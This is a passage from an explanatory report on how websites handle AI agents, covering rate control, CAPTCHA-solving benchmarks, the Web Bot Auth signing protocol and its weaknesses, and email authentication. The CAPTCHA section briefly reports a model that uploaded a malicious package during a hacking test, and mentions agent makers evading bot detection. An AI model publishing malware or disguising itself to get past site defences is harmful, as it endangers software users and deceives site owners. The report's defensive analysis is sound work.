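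An operator could set its rate for each site by additive increase and multiplicative decrease. If two operators were sending the hotel 100 and 700 requests a second, the gap of 600 would shrink to 75 after both halved their rates three times, without either knowing about the other. The explicit signals are better than those Jacobson had, since a Retry-After header can specify how long to wait, but they are also more ambiguous. A lost packet usually meant a full queue, but a site may refuse an agent because it doesn't want agents at all, in which case the agent should leave rather than return more slowly.

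Giving operators equal shares would repeat the mistake that Briscoe criticized, though. If one operator has 1,000 users on the site and another has 10, and each operator gets 400 requests a second, each of the smaller operator's users gets 100 times as many requests. Sharing by user would be fairer, but the site would need to check how many users each operator has, since an operator could get a larger share by inventing users, just as a downloader does by opening more connections.

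### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that a website often pays for bandwidth and computing as it uses them. Briscoe observes that once a provider has built a network, carrying more data costs it nothing extra until the network becomes congested. TCP suits those economics because it keeps speeding up until something overflows, so less capacity is wasted. If a crawler followed Jacobson's rules perfectly on a website, it would speed up to the limit of what the site could serve and stay near it, and the owner would pay for the traffic. The crawler that ran up Read the Docs' bandwidth bill would have had no reason to slow down under those rules unless the server had started refusing its requests. To use this kind of control, a site would have to tell crawlers to slow down well before it reached capacity, at whatever level of automated traffic it was willing to pay for.

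Agents also have less incentive to back off than senders did in 1988, when a careless sender damaged its own transfers. An agent that keeps sending requests to a busy site loses little when the site refuses it, and it may get its page ahead of a more patient rival. Operators compete on how quickly their products answer, so one that backs off alone may look slow. Floyd foresaw the same problem with vendors who might advertise a "faster TCP", each more aggressive than the last, until nobody was avoiding congestion.

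One condition that helped in 1988 still partly holds. Openly identified AI traffic is concentrated in a few companies, Meta above all, so if a handful of operators agreed on how to back off, the agreement would cover much of that traffic. It would not cover scrapers that spread their requests over residential addresses. Floyd and Fall's test for unresponsive senders doesn't work when each address makes a single request, because there is no rate to reduce.

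Finally, network engineers count data as useful if the receiver gets it. Floyd and Fall did consider lines filled with data that users no longer wanted, but on the web the site often objects to sending a page that the recipient is happy to get. For example, a crawler may copy a newspaper's archive for a product that people use instead of visiting the newspaper's site. If the crawler halves its rate, it still copies every article, but over two weeks instead of one.

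## Can CAPTCHAs still tell people from agents?

CAPTCHAs separate people from agents much less reliably than they once did. The best agents now do about as well as people on some common puzzles, and most of them get through if a site allows several attempts. Researchers can still design puzzles that people find easy and current agents fail. Even then, a correct solution shows only that a person was involved at some point, which often isn't what the site needs to know.

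### From distorted letters to risk scores

In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began using the first known CAPTCHA to stop programs from submitting spam to its index. Spam fell by 95 percent, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* (2026). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later coined the name, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues proposed testing visitors with a problem that most people can solve and no existing program can. They reasoned that either the test would keep programs out or whoever broke it would have solved an open problem in AI.

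Software learned to read distorted letters, so designers distorted them further, until many people couldn't read them either. Google, which bought the reCAPTCHA service in 2009, moved to grids of photographs ("select all images with traffic lights") and then to a version that shows no puzzle. IBM's *What is CAPTCHA?* describes this as a shift from judging a single task to judging patterns of activity.

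The service's script collects browser and behaviour signals on the site's pages, and the service returns a score estimating how likely the visitor is to be a person. The site blocks visitors who score below a threshold it chooses, or shows them a puzzle.

Suppose 9,000 people and 1,000 programs visit the hotel site, and its threshold flags 90 percent of the programs and 3 percent of the people. The site then flags 900 programs and 270 people, so nearly a quarter of the flagged visitors are people. A more lenient threshold would flag fewer people but let more programs through.

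CAPTCHAs that don't show a puzzle collect personal data instead. According to United Nations University, reCAPTCHA collects data that include previously visited websites, mouse movements, hardware details, installed fonts and whether the visitor is logged in. France's data protection authority objected that reCAPTCHA used excessive personal data for purposes other than security. In April 2026 Google changed its legal role from controller of the data to processor, which makes the website responsible for deciding what the data are for. Cloudflare's alternative, Turnstile, sets no tracking cookies, but it also examines the browser.

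### How often agents pass

Published tests differ mainly in where their puzzles came from. Teoh, Lin and colleagues built an agent named Halligan for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025) and tested it on 26 types of puzzle, chosen partly because popular websites used them. Luo, Li and colleagues assembled a smaller set of 20 types for *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) and also tested people. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on Google's public demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, the photo-grid version. Roundtable is developing its own way to verify people.

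Three of the 2026 tests cover a broad range of puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models ten kinds of puzzle. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 websites, found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of them, and weighted each type by how often visitors were likely to meet it. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used new puzzles of the same types as those in Luo and colleagues' set. The last test, *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tried a new design that hides words, objects and human figures in fields of dots, so that a viewer can see them only when the dots move.

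| Test | Puzzles | Agents' success (%) | People's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025) | 2,600 | Halligan 60.7 | – |
| Luo and colleagues (2025) | 225 | OpenAI o3 40.0 | 93.3 |
| Roundtable (late 2025) | 75 trials, several puzzles each | Claude Sonnet 4.5 60; Gemini 2.5 Pro 56; GPT-5 28 | – |
| Song and colleagues (June 2026) | Ten types | Claude Opus 4.6 90.0; Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8; GPT-5.4 70.0 | – |
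| Wu and colleagues (July 2026) | 1,000 | Their own trained model 49.6; Gemini 2.5 Pro 40.2; o4-mini 33.7 | – |
| *CaptchaArena* (September 2026) | 4,000 | Its own trained model 71.7; Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.2; GPT-5.4 49.4 | 94.1 |
| *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (September 2026) | 600 | Best agent 16.8 | 99.6 |

(A dash means that the main results include no success rate for people.)

These scores don't form a trend because they depend heavily on which puzzles are used. GPT-5.4 solved 70.0 percent of one set, 49.4 percent of another and at most 16.8 percent of the moving dots. *Open CaptchaWorld* and *CaptchaArena*, which use the same types of puzzle, offer the fairest comparison over time. The best general-purpose model rose from 40.0 to 69.2 percent, while people stayed at about 94. Some of that gain may come from better tools for operating the browser. In Wu and colleagues' test,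 four agents scored zero on six types of puzzle because their software could not perform the necessary actions, such as dragging a piece into place.

People also do worse on the most common puzzles than their high averages suggest. Wu and colleagues estimate that two kinds of picture grid account for about 71 percent of the CAPTCHAs a visitor sees. In *CaptchaArena*, the two human testers solved only 65.5 percent of the grids with nine separate images, and GPT-5.4 solved 64.0 percent. When the puzzle was a single picture cut into squares, people solved 73.5 percent and no model solved more than 12.5 percent. Whether a CAPTCHA separates people from agents can therefore depend on which of these two similar-looking grids a site uses.

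Checking how a visitor reached the answer helps too. Song and colleagues retested eight of their ten puzzle types, this time also requiring clicks and drags consistent with solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0 to 23.8 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45.0 percent. Without a human score, though, it's unclear how many people the rule would have rejected.

For models released since the summer of 2026, the evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Lausson (2026), in *« I'm Not a Robot »*, reported that GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs with levels such as parking a car. No site uses the game for security. The same month, Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quoted an account of a powerful Claude model that went back and forth over which of several shapes was the odd one out until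 the puzzle expired. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, explains that the model, Mythos 5, needed an account on a public index of Python software during a hacking test, and that the CAPTCHA took up hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript. The model eventually uploaded its malicious package, so the CAPTCHA only delayed it.

New CAPTCHA designs can tell people from agents for a while. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) argues that agents have invalidated the assumption behind existing puzzles, but that people and agents still differ substantially in ability. *Spatial CAPTCHA* relies on one such difference, the ability to imagine objects from another angle. In *CaptchaArena*, training a small model on similar puzzles raised the share it solved from 11.4 percent to 71.7 percent, which suggests how agents catch up. The trained model solved only 51.0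 percent of Luo and colleagues' puzzles and 20.0 percent of Teoh and colleagues', so an unfamiliar puzzle still gives a site some protection until developers have enough examples to train on.

### Several tries, and hired solvers

Sites have to allow retries because people make mistakes, and this makes a modest success rate much more useful to an agent. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing at least once in *n* tries is

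1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that succeeds on 40 percent of tries will pass within three tries 78 percent of the time. The moving-dot puzzles offer six answers, so a program that guesses at random will pass within three tries 42 percent of the time. Requiring two correct answers in a row would cut a guesser's chance to 2.8 percent per try and still admit 99 percent of people.

Real tries aren't fully independent. Before its last stage of training, *CaptchaArena*'s model solved 70.5 percent of puzzles on one try and 86.0 percent within five, whereas the formula gives 99.8 percent for five tries. The model was retrying the same puzzles, and it could hardly ever solve some of them. If a site offered a different kind of puzzle after each failure, the agent's success rate would rise closer to the formula's.

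Roundtable's 60 percent already includes retries, so the formula doesn't apply to it. The researchers told each agent to try up to five puzzles, and many tried more. On individual puzzles, the best success rate for any model was 56.3 percent on plain grids and 1.9 percent on grids with objects spanning several squares. If the 75 trials were divided equally, Claude succeeded in only one more trial than Gemini.

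Allowing fewer tries would keep out more agents, but also more people. On the nine-image grids, a limit of three independent tries would barely distinguish between the two, rejecting 4.1 percent of people and 4.7 percent of visits by GPT-5.4.

An attacker whose software can't solve a CAPTCHA can pay a solving service, which passes the puzzle to a worker and sends back the answer. The CAPTCHA has worked as designed, since a person did solve it, but the program still gets through. A harder puzzle doesn't help if people can still solve it. *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, observes that a question meant to establish identity has become a cost that an attacker can outsource.

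### What the tests cost people

Visual CAPTCHAs took people 9.8 seconds on average in a 2010 study cited by United Nations University. At that rate, 10,000 visitors a day to the hotel would spend a combined 27 hours solving them. In a later study, people mistyped 8.66 percent of text CAPTCHAs on the first attempt, and nearly 30 percent when capital letters mattered.

Some visitors leave rather than solve a CAPTCHA. In 2011, one company replaced the CAPTCHA on its sign-up form with hidden spam checks, and the share of visitors who completed the form rose from 48 to 64 percent. This was only one form, so the size of the effect may differ on other sites, but a business can lose more customers to a CAPTCHA than to spam.

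CAPTCHAs burden disabled people the most. A blind visitor can't see a picture grid, and the audio alternative took 28.4 seconds on average, and up to half of users gave up. People with tremors may struggle to click small squares or drag a slider before time runs out, and people with dyslexia or attention disorders may find the instructions hard to follow under pressure. Risk scores let many of them skip the puzzle, but someone who navigates by keyboard makes no mouse movements for the script to analyse, and so may look less like a person.

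Criminals also exploit people's habit of following CAPTCHA instructions. United Nations University reports that campaigns using fake CAPTCHAs, which trick people into installing malicious software, were behind 58 percent of the incidents one security firm could identify in 2025. Such problems are one reason companies are looking for replacements, including anonymous tokens and the protocol that Cloudflare and browser makers are developing.

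### Raising the price of bulk abuse

Even so, CAPTCHAs can be useful, because a site may only need to make abuse unprofitable. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic, with a task that is easy for a person but expensive for software. On that view, AltaVista's test succeeded even though some spam got through.

If each attempt at a CAPTCHA costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each pass costs *c*/*p* on average. Cutting an agent's success rate from 40 to 4 percent therefore makes each pass ten times as expensive. But however hard the puzzle is, the agent's operator never has to pay more per pass than a hired solver charges. Suppose, for illustration, that a solver charges a fifth of a cent. That would deter a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent from each fake account, but not a ticket tout who makes $50 on each seat.

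CAPTCHAs are also becoming a weaker defence as the software that solves them gets cheaper. Halligan typically needed about 11 seconds per try, so at its success rate each pass took roughly 18 seconds of computer time, compared with about 10 seconds of a person's attention. A hundred copies could pass 100,000 times in five hours. Solving CAPTCHAs through a commercial AI service used to cost more than hiring people, according to United Nations University, but open models now run on an ordinary laptop for the price of the electricity.

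CAPTCHAs do even less to limit load, because sites rarely repeat them on every page. A crawler may solve one and then fetch 10,000 pages, so the site must also cap the number of requests allowed per solved CAPTCHA. United Nations University tested a solver against its own websites and found that the most effective defence was limiting repeated solves from one IP address and taking the address's reputation into account. Combining these measures can still deter careless bulk abuse, although collectors can weaken them by renting many addresses.

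### The customer's agent and the hired abuser

Even a CAPTCHA that identified people perfectly would often make the wrong decision. Consider four visitors to the hotel site:

| Visitor | What a perfect CAPTCHA does | What the hotel wants |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller booking by hand | Admits | Admit |
| An agent booking for a traveller | Refuses | Admit |
| A person hired to open fake accounts | Admits | Refuse |
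| A program opening fake accounts | Refuses | Refuse |

Better puzzles can't correct the second and third rows, because they only test whether the visitor is human. The hotel needs to know whether the visitor will pay for a room, and whether it can hold someone responsible if the booking is fraudulent. Being human is weak evidence on both points once honest customers also send software.

In February 2026, hCaptcha, which sells a widely used CAPTCHA, wrote that real people still made minimal use of browser agents, though it expected that use to grow. A site that refused all agents at that time therefore probably lost few sales. hCaptcha also complained that some makers of browser agents try to evade detection in the same ways as attackers. A test that refuses every agent encourages this, because an agent gains nothing by identifying itself as software.

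An agent could pass the puzzle to its user, which would keep a person involved. But the user would have to be available whenever a site presented a puzzle, which would defeat much of the purpose of sending an agent. The hotel also couldn't distinguish a traveller who solves a puzzle for an agent from a worker who solves one for a spammer.

*aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes the reverse test, a challenge to verify that the visitor is a capable AI agent. This could be useful for a service meant only for agents, but it wouldn't help a hotel's website tell a customer's agent from a thief's, because both would pass equally easily.

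## How can an agent prove which operator it belongs to?

An operator can have its agents sign every request with a cryptographic key, so a website can check the signature against a key the operator has published. The leading design is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025 and which OpenAI and Google, among others, already use. It identifies the sender by a name that other clients can't forge, but the name is only a web address, and the site still has to decide whether to trust whoever controls it.

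### Why names, address lists and shared secrets fall short

User-Agent strings are easy to fake, and even a genuine agent's string may not name its operator. *ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025) describes a logged visit from ChatGPT's agent in which the string was that of Chrome on a Mac, although another header named Linux. Only the signature headers tied the request to OpenAI.

Published IP lists work better, at least for large companies. In the same investigation, Willison confirmed a visit from Microsoft's Bingbot with a Microsoft lookup tool, and one from the Russian search engine Yandex by looking up the name registered to its IP address. Smaller operators usually rent machines from a cloud platform, which makes their lists less convincing. The platform and the operator both publish the same addresses, and Meunier and Major point out that little connects the operator's list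 to the company actually using the machines. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner.

A site and an operator could instead agree on a secret that the agent sends with each request, like an API key. This is practical for a few partners, but 100 operators and a million sites would need 100 million separate secrets. If an operator used the same secret everywhere, any site that received it could pose as that operator to all the others.

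### From published key to verified request

Public-key signatures avoid this problem. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. It can use the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature, and any change to the message makes the check fail.

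Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Suppose a company at agents.example runs the agent that is looking for a hotel room in Lisbon. Under the September 2026 draft, the exchange goes like this:

1. The company publishes its public key in a small file called a key directory, at `https://agents.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
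2. For each request, the agent chooses the parts to sign, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and computes the signature.
3. The hotel's server reads the company's web address from the request. If it doesn't already have the keys, it fetches the directory and keeps a copy.
4. The server works out from the request what the agent should have signed, checks the signature against the public key, and checks that it has not expired.

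The company and the hotel need no earlier contact. The request might look like this, with invented values and extra line breaks:

```
GET /rooms?city=lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;
    keyid="poqkLGiy...";tag="web-bot-auth"
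Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The label `sig1` links the three signature headers:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the address where the site can find the keys. By itself this is only a claim, and Meunier and Major forbid sites to base any policy on it until they have checked the signature.
- **Signature-Input** lists what the agent signed. Here `@authority` is the site's name, `@method` is GET and `@path` is `/rooms`. The agent must also sign its own Signature-Agent entry, so nobody can substitute another address. The two times count seconds since the start of 1970 and are a minute apart. The `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key, which tells the site which key in the directory to use, and the `tag` marks the signature as one made for Web Bot Auth.
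- **Signature** holds the signature itself.

What the agent actually signs is a short text made from these values, beginning like this:

```
"@authority": hotel.example
"@method": GET
"@path": /rooms
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.example"
```

The last line repeats the contents of Signature-Input. Both sides must build this text identically, down to each quotation mark. *Chasing Signatures*, by SeatGeek, a ticket seller that wrote its own checking software, describes several early errors of this kind. For example, SeatGeek's engineers had to leave the search terms out of the path and avoid putting a second pair of quotation marks around the agent's address.

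To change its key, an operator publishes the new key beside the old one, which it later removes. Its web address stays the same, so a site's rules and records for that operator carry over.

Meunier and Major put the signature in the request so that the site can still check it after the request passes through intermediaries such as a CDN. At an IETF meeting in Montréal, Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a less resource-intensive method, in which the client proves its identity when it opens the encrypted connection (IETF, 2025). But many connections end at a CDN, which opens another one to the site's own server, so the client's proof does not reach that server.

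### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that web address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised. A fraudster can register an address with a reassuring name, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

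The signature does let a site recognise the same party again. The hotel can record what agents.example does, give it its own rate limit, and block it after abuse, even if its agents change IP addresses every hour. But the operator can abandon a blocked web address and set up another, so a site has good reason to give unfamiliar web addresses a small allowance and raise it as they build up a record.

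A careless site can still credit a request to the wrong operator. At the Montréal meeting, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own address. The September draft deals with a more dangerous mistake, in which a site remembers keys without remembering where each one came from. An attacker could exploit it in two steps:

1. The attacker sends an ordinary signed request from evil.example. The site fetches the attacker's key and stores it.
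2. The attacker signs a second request with the same key but names `https://agents.example` as its address. The site recognises the key, finds that the signature matches and credits the request to agents.example.

The real company could neither detect nor stop this, because the site would never consult the company's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together. Hoyland's case is less serious for requests, because copying a public key doesn't let the copier sign anything, and the genuine operator's signatures cover its own address.

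An unsigned request could come from a person, a crawler whose operator doesn't know about the protocol, or a scraper in disguise. This limits how well signatures protect an operator from impostors, although the IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the working group on Web Bot Auth, lists protection against impersonation as one of its purposes. If a request arrives under the name Google-Agent without a signature, the hotel can't reject it as a fake, because Google signs only some of that agent's requests. Sites can detect impostors by a missing signature only when an operator signs every request and the sites know that it does.

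One request can also carry two signatures. In the draft's example, a user named Alice has an agent that uses another company's remote browser. The agent signs its part of the request, then the browser company signs the request, including the agent's signature, and sends it to a hotel. The hotel can verify that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the company to act. Neither signature identifies Alice, because the protocol leaves user identity and delegation to other work.

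Signing suits hosted agents better than local ones. A hosted agent's private key can stay on the operator's machines, but a key inside a browser extension would be on every customer's computer, where any customer could copy it. Giving each installation its own key would fix that, but the keys would identify individual users across websites, and Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a person. The operator could instead sign each request remotely, but this would add a delay and let the operator see what its users request.

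### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Somebody who obtains a signed request can send it again until it expires. How much they can do with it depends on what the agent signed:

| Parts signed | What a copier can send to the hotel |
|---|---|
| Site name only | Any request at all |
| Site name, method and path | The same kind of request to `/rooms`, with any search terms |
| Method and full web address | The same search again |
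| Method, full address and a digest of the request's contents | The same booking again |

The draft requires a signature to cover only what the first row lists, plus the Signature-Agent entry. Signing the full address is safer, but the signature will break if a proxy reorders the search terms. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which is a long time for one that covers only the site's name.

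The ChatGPT requests that Willison and SeatGeek captured in August 2025 fall in the second row, and their signatures were valid for an hour. During that hour, anyone who copied SeatGeek's request could, in principle, have used it to search for different events. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, so a copier would need access to the site's logs or to an intermediary such as a CDN, and could use the copy only against the same site.

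To stop a request from being reused even once, the agent can include a nonce, a value it uses only once, and the site can refuse any nonce it has already seen. ChatGPT's requests include one. But the site has to store recent nonces and share them across all its servers, or a copier could send the request to a server that hasn't seen it. According to the guide *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare doesn't check nonces in its general verification and instead recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. That seems reasonable for reading pages but too weak for payments, where one repeated request could cause a second purchase.

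A stolen private key is worse, because the draft has no way to revoke it. The operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but a site may keep using its stored copy until that copy expires. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could impersonate the operator for up to a day after the operator discovers the theft. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy. These limit the damage from a copied signature, but a thief with the key can sign new requests. An operator could tell sites to refresh their copies every few minutes, but this would increase traffic to its directory.

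### The cost of checking

SeatGeek found that verification added 600 to 900 microseconds to each ChatGPT request, or about 3 percent of its gateway's average response time. It checked only requests with signature headers, so human customers' requests were unaffected. The cryptography itself is much faster. In SeatGeek's benchmark, one processor core could check about 70,000 signatures a second, so checking all 5,000 requests a second in the hotel surge described earlier would take about 7 percent of a core. A site with enough computing capacity to serve a page almost certainly has enough to check the signature on the request.

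Fetching keys is riskier, because the client chooses the address that the site must visit. An attacker could name a directory that is enormous, very slow to respond, or inside the site's private network. Thousands of requests naming unfamiliar addresses could also trigger thousands of fetches. Meunier and Major advise sites to cap the size and duration of each fetch, refuse private network addresses, and combine simultaneous fetches of the same directory. A site can also cache a failed fetch for up to five minutes instead of retrying immediately.

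If a directory is unreachable, the site should treat the request as unverified rather than invalid. The operator may just be having an outage, which would affect its agents on many sites at once. For the same reason, sites must not discard stored keys just because a fetch failed.

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site can also save time by sending the page before it checks the signature, then penalising the sender's later requests if the check fails. This is fine for a public hotel page, but the hotel should check the signature before it accepts a booking.

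### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI began signing its agent's requests on July 25, 2025, according to DataDome. The following month, Cloudflare created a category of "signed agents" on its network. According to Lee, its first members were ChatGPT agent, Goose (from the payments company Block), and the remote-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

Google added instructions on May 4, 2026 for checking its agents' signatures, as some of those agents began to sign requests, according to Google's *Changelog*. Google still calls the system experimental and advises sites to keep using IP addresses, reverse DNS lookups and User-Agent strings as well. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* says that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs requests by default. The directory describes the protocol as "still niche on the open web".

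OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, updated in late November 2026, lists four companies that verify OpenAI's signatures automatically: Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel. A site that uses another provider may have to verify them itself. SeatGeek first wanted to check signatures on Fastly's network, but the configuration language it used there didn't support OpenAI's signing algorithm, so it moved the check to its own gateway.

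Operators also have a growing incentive to sign their requests. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify, which provides software for online shops, announced in May 2026 that authenticated bots and agents could qualify for higher rate limits.

These adopters matter commercially, but hosted agents do most of the documented signing, and agents made up less than 1 percent of traffic in the figures reported earlier. Signing will do little to reduce server load until the large training crawlers sign as well. Even then, the crawlers most likely to sign are those that already identify themselves and obey robots.txt.

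The standard is behind schedule. The working group had planned to send its specifications for final approval by April 30, 2026, but it did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft as its starting point until September 1. Deployed versions have also begun to differ from the text. OpenAI's instructions still show an older, unlabelled form of the Signature-Agent header. Sites may accept it, but the draft now requires signers to use the labelled form.

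### Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes

A shop that receives a signed request may care less about the agent's web address than about whether it will be paid. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare worked with Visa on the Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on Agent Pay, which both use Web Bot Auth for this purpose. American Express also planned to build on Web Bot Auth.

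Developers register their agents with Visa or Mastercard, which publishes the agents' public keys in its own directory. A valid signature then shows that the key belongs to a registered agent. This partly fills the gap that the basic protocol leaves, because a company with its own reputation at stake has accepted the agent. How much assurance this gives depends on how carefully the card network examines applicants, which Lohe and Allen don't describe.

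The schemes also distinguish browsing from buying. An agent signs with the tag `agent-browser-auth` while it looks at products and `agent-payer-auth` when it pays, so the hotel could let an agent search freely but apply stricter checks to payments. Every signature must include a nonce, and for these schemes Cloudflare does reject nonces it has seen recently. The card network can also link the agent to a cardholder, which raises separate questions about identifying users.

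The card networks' tags don't conform to the September 2026 draft, which requires every signature to carry the tag `web-bot-auth` and allows a site to discard any signature that doesn't. (The sample request that Lohe and Allen print carries `web-bot-auth`, despite their description.) The draft allows several signatures on a request, so an agent could attach one of each kind. Otherwise, a site would need software that supports the card networks' versions.

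Cloudflare also planned a setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a shop's other bot and firewall rules. SeatGeek's engineers instead kept all their existing defences, because a compromised or badly built agent can send harmful requests with valid signatures. Their approach seems the better default, because registration makes an agent easier to trace after something goes wrong but doesn't stop a thief from instructing it.

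### Agent cards and registries

Even an honest operator's web address tells a site very little about what its agent does. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators also publish an agent card, a short file of facts about the agent. The company in the hotel example might publish this one:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://agents.example/card",
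  "client_name": "Example Travel Agent",
  "contacts": ["mailto:abuse@agents.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://agents.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "search",
    "rfc9309-product-token": "ExampleTravel",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "rate-control": "429",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps"
  }
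}
```

The `jwks_uri` line points to the company's keys. The `trigger` line distinguishes user-triggered fetchers from crawlers. The two lines that begin with `rfc9309` give the agent's name for use in robots.txt and state whether the operator promises that the agent will obey the file. If the second of these is missing, a site should assume there is no such promise. The name would help site owners avoid mistakes like writing `anthropic-ai` when they mean ClaudeBot. The last two lines state that the agent slows down when it receives status code 429 and that its expected request rate is 10 a second on average and 100 at most.

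All of these are the operator's own claims, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites to treat them as verified behaviour, but some are easy to test. If the hotel's logs show agents.example sending 400 requests a second, or fetching pages that robots.txt disallows, the hotel has evidence that a named operator broke a public promise. A false statement of purpose is much harder to detect, as are violations of the training preferences in robots.txt.

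A registry is a text file that lists one agent per line, usually by the web address of its keys or its card. Anyone can host one, either publicly, for example on GitHub, or with restricted access. A site that subscribes to a registry of addresses still fetches each operator's keys itself, so the registry's maintainer can leave an operator out but can't forge its signatures.

The proposal is less mature than the signing protocol. Version 04, dated October 27, 2026, is an individual draft that the working group has not adopted, and it expires on April 30, 2027. The formats for rate limits and purposes are unsettled, so software couldn't yet reliably compare those entries across operators.

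### Open verification and private lists

Critics of Web Bot Auth worry that a company with enough customers will use its list of accepted agents to control access to websites. To join Cloudflare's signed-agents list, an operator fills in a form, and Cloudflare decides whether the agent complies with its policy. Crawlbase, which sells web scraping and so has an interest in the matter, points out that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on July 1, 2025, the same day it added Web Bot Auth to its verified-bots programme as a way for crawlers to be recognised.

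Similar fears dominated the Montréal meeting in November 2025. Daniel Gillmor thought that if sites and scrapers kept trying to outwit each other anyway, the protocol might only create "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Mark Nottingham, who had argued for starting the work, acknowledged a risk that bots would become concentrated in a few companies as reputations built up. So many people disagreed with the group's charter that the chairs set aside the detailed proposals. John Levine compared the problem to email spam and recommended studying how people had tried to stop it, including the bad ideas.

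The reply is that the protocol doesn't need a gatekeeper, because operators publish their keys and any site may fetch them and check signatures without asking Cloudflare or anyone else. SeatGeek did so and released its software for others to use, and Google publishes instructions for sites that want to do the same. Akamai presented the underlying standards in 2025 as a way to validate bots without fixed lists or private partnerships. Cloudflare's directory is also public, so a rival could compile its own list from entries such as *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, which gives the address of the agent's keys.

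That reply is right about checking signatures, which is easy and open to everyone. But a site must also decide which of the many valid addresses to admit, and few owners have time to research them. Under OpenAI's instructions, an Akamai customer who wants to admit OpenAI's browser selects "ChatGPT Agent" from Akamai's list of verified bots, and a Cloudflare customer finds it among the named agents in Cloudflare's settings. A new operator with equally valid signatures may not appear in either place. Independent registries could make site owners less dependent on these lists if CDNs let customers subscribe to the registries.

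Alissa Cooper raised a more basic objection in Montréal, asking whether sites care who a bot is or only how it behaves. Identity is a poor guide to how a new operator will behave, and a well-known operator can still overload a server. The best answer is that a site needs a stable name for each operator to build up a record of its behaviour. But Cooper's objection holds for a single visit by an unfamiliar agent, where the site learns more from a rate limit than from the signature.

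Some automated visitors also have good reason to remain anonymous. Gillmor's example was a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, to check the prices a shop would show an unknown person. If the bot signs its requests, the shop can show it better prices or block it. Meunier and Major say that an agent meant to remain anonymous should not use their protocol, and that a missing signature gives a site no grounds for suspicion. But they can't stop sites from refusing unsigned automated traffic, and if most sites did, the Consumer Reports bot would have to pose as a human shopper.

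## What did sender authentication do for email spam?

Sender authentication made it much harder to forge an email's sender, but it didn't separate good senders from bad, because spammers could authenticate too. Its larger, indirect benefit was that mail providers could reliably tie messages to a domain name, record how that domain behaved, and filter its mail accordingly. Web Bot Auth could do the same for agents, but email took about twenty years to reach this point and needed pressure from the largest providers.

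### Open relays and blocklists

Under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from the early 1980s, the sending computer supplies the sender's address, and the original protocol had no way to verify it. This suited a small network of universities and research laboratories. Their servers also relayed mail for strangers, because many machines had no direct connection to the recipient's.

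In the 1990s spammers exploited both habits. A spammer could send one message and thousands of recipients' addresses to an open relay, a server that forwarded mail from anyone to anyone. The relay's owner paid for the bandwidth and took the blame. Administrators responded by closing their relays, so each server handled only mail to or from its own users.

Shared blocklists gave slower administrators a reason to close their open relays. A blocklist contains IP addresses that have sent spam or would relay it. When a server connects from 192.0.2.10, the receiver looks up a name such as `10.2.0.192.blocklist.example` in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and refuses the mail if the entry exists. Administrators who left a relay open would soon find other servers refusing mail from their own users.

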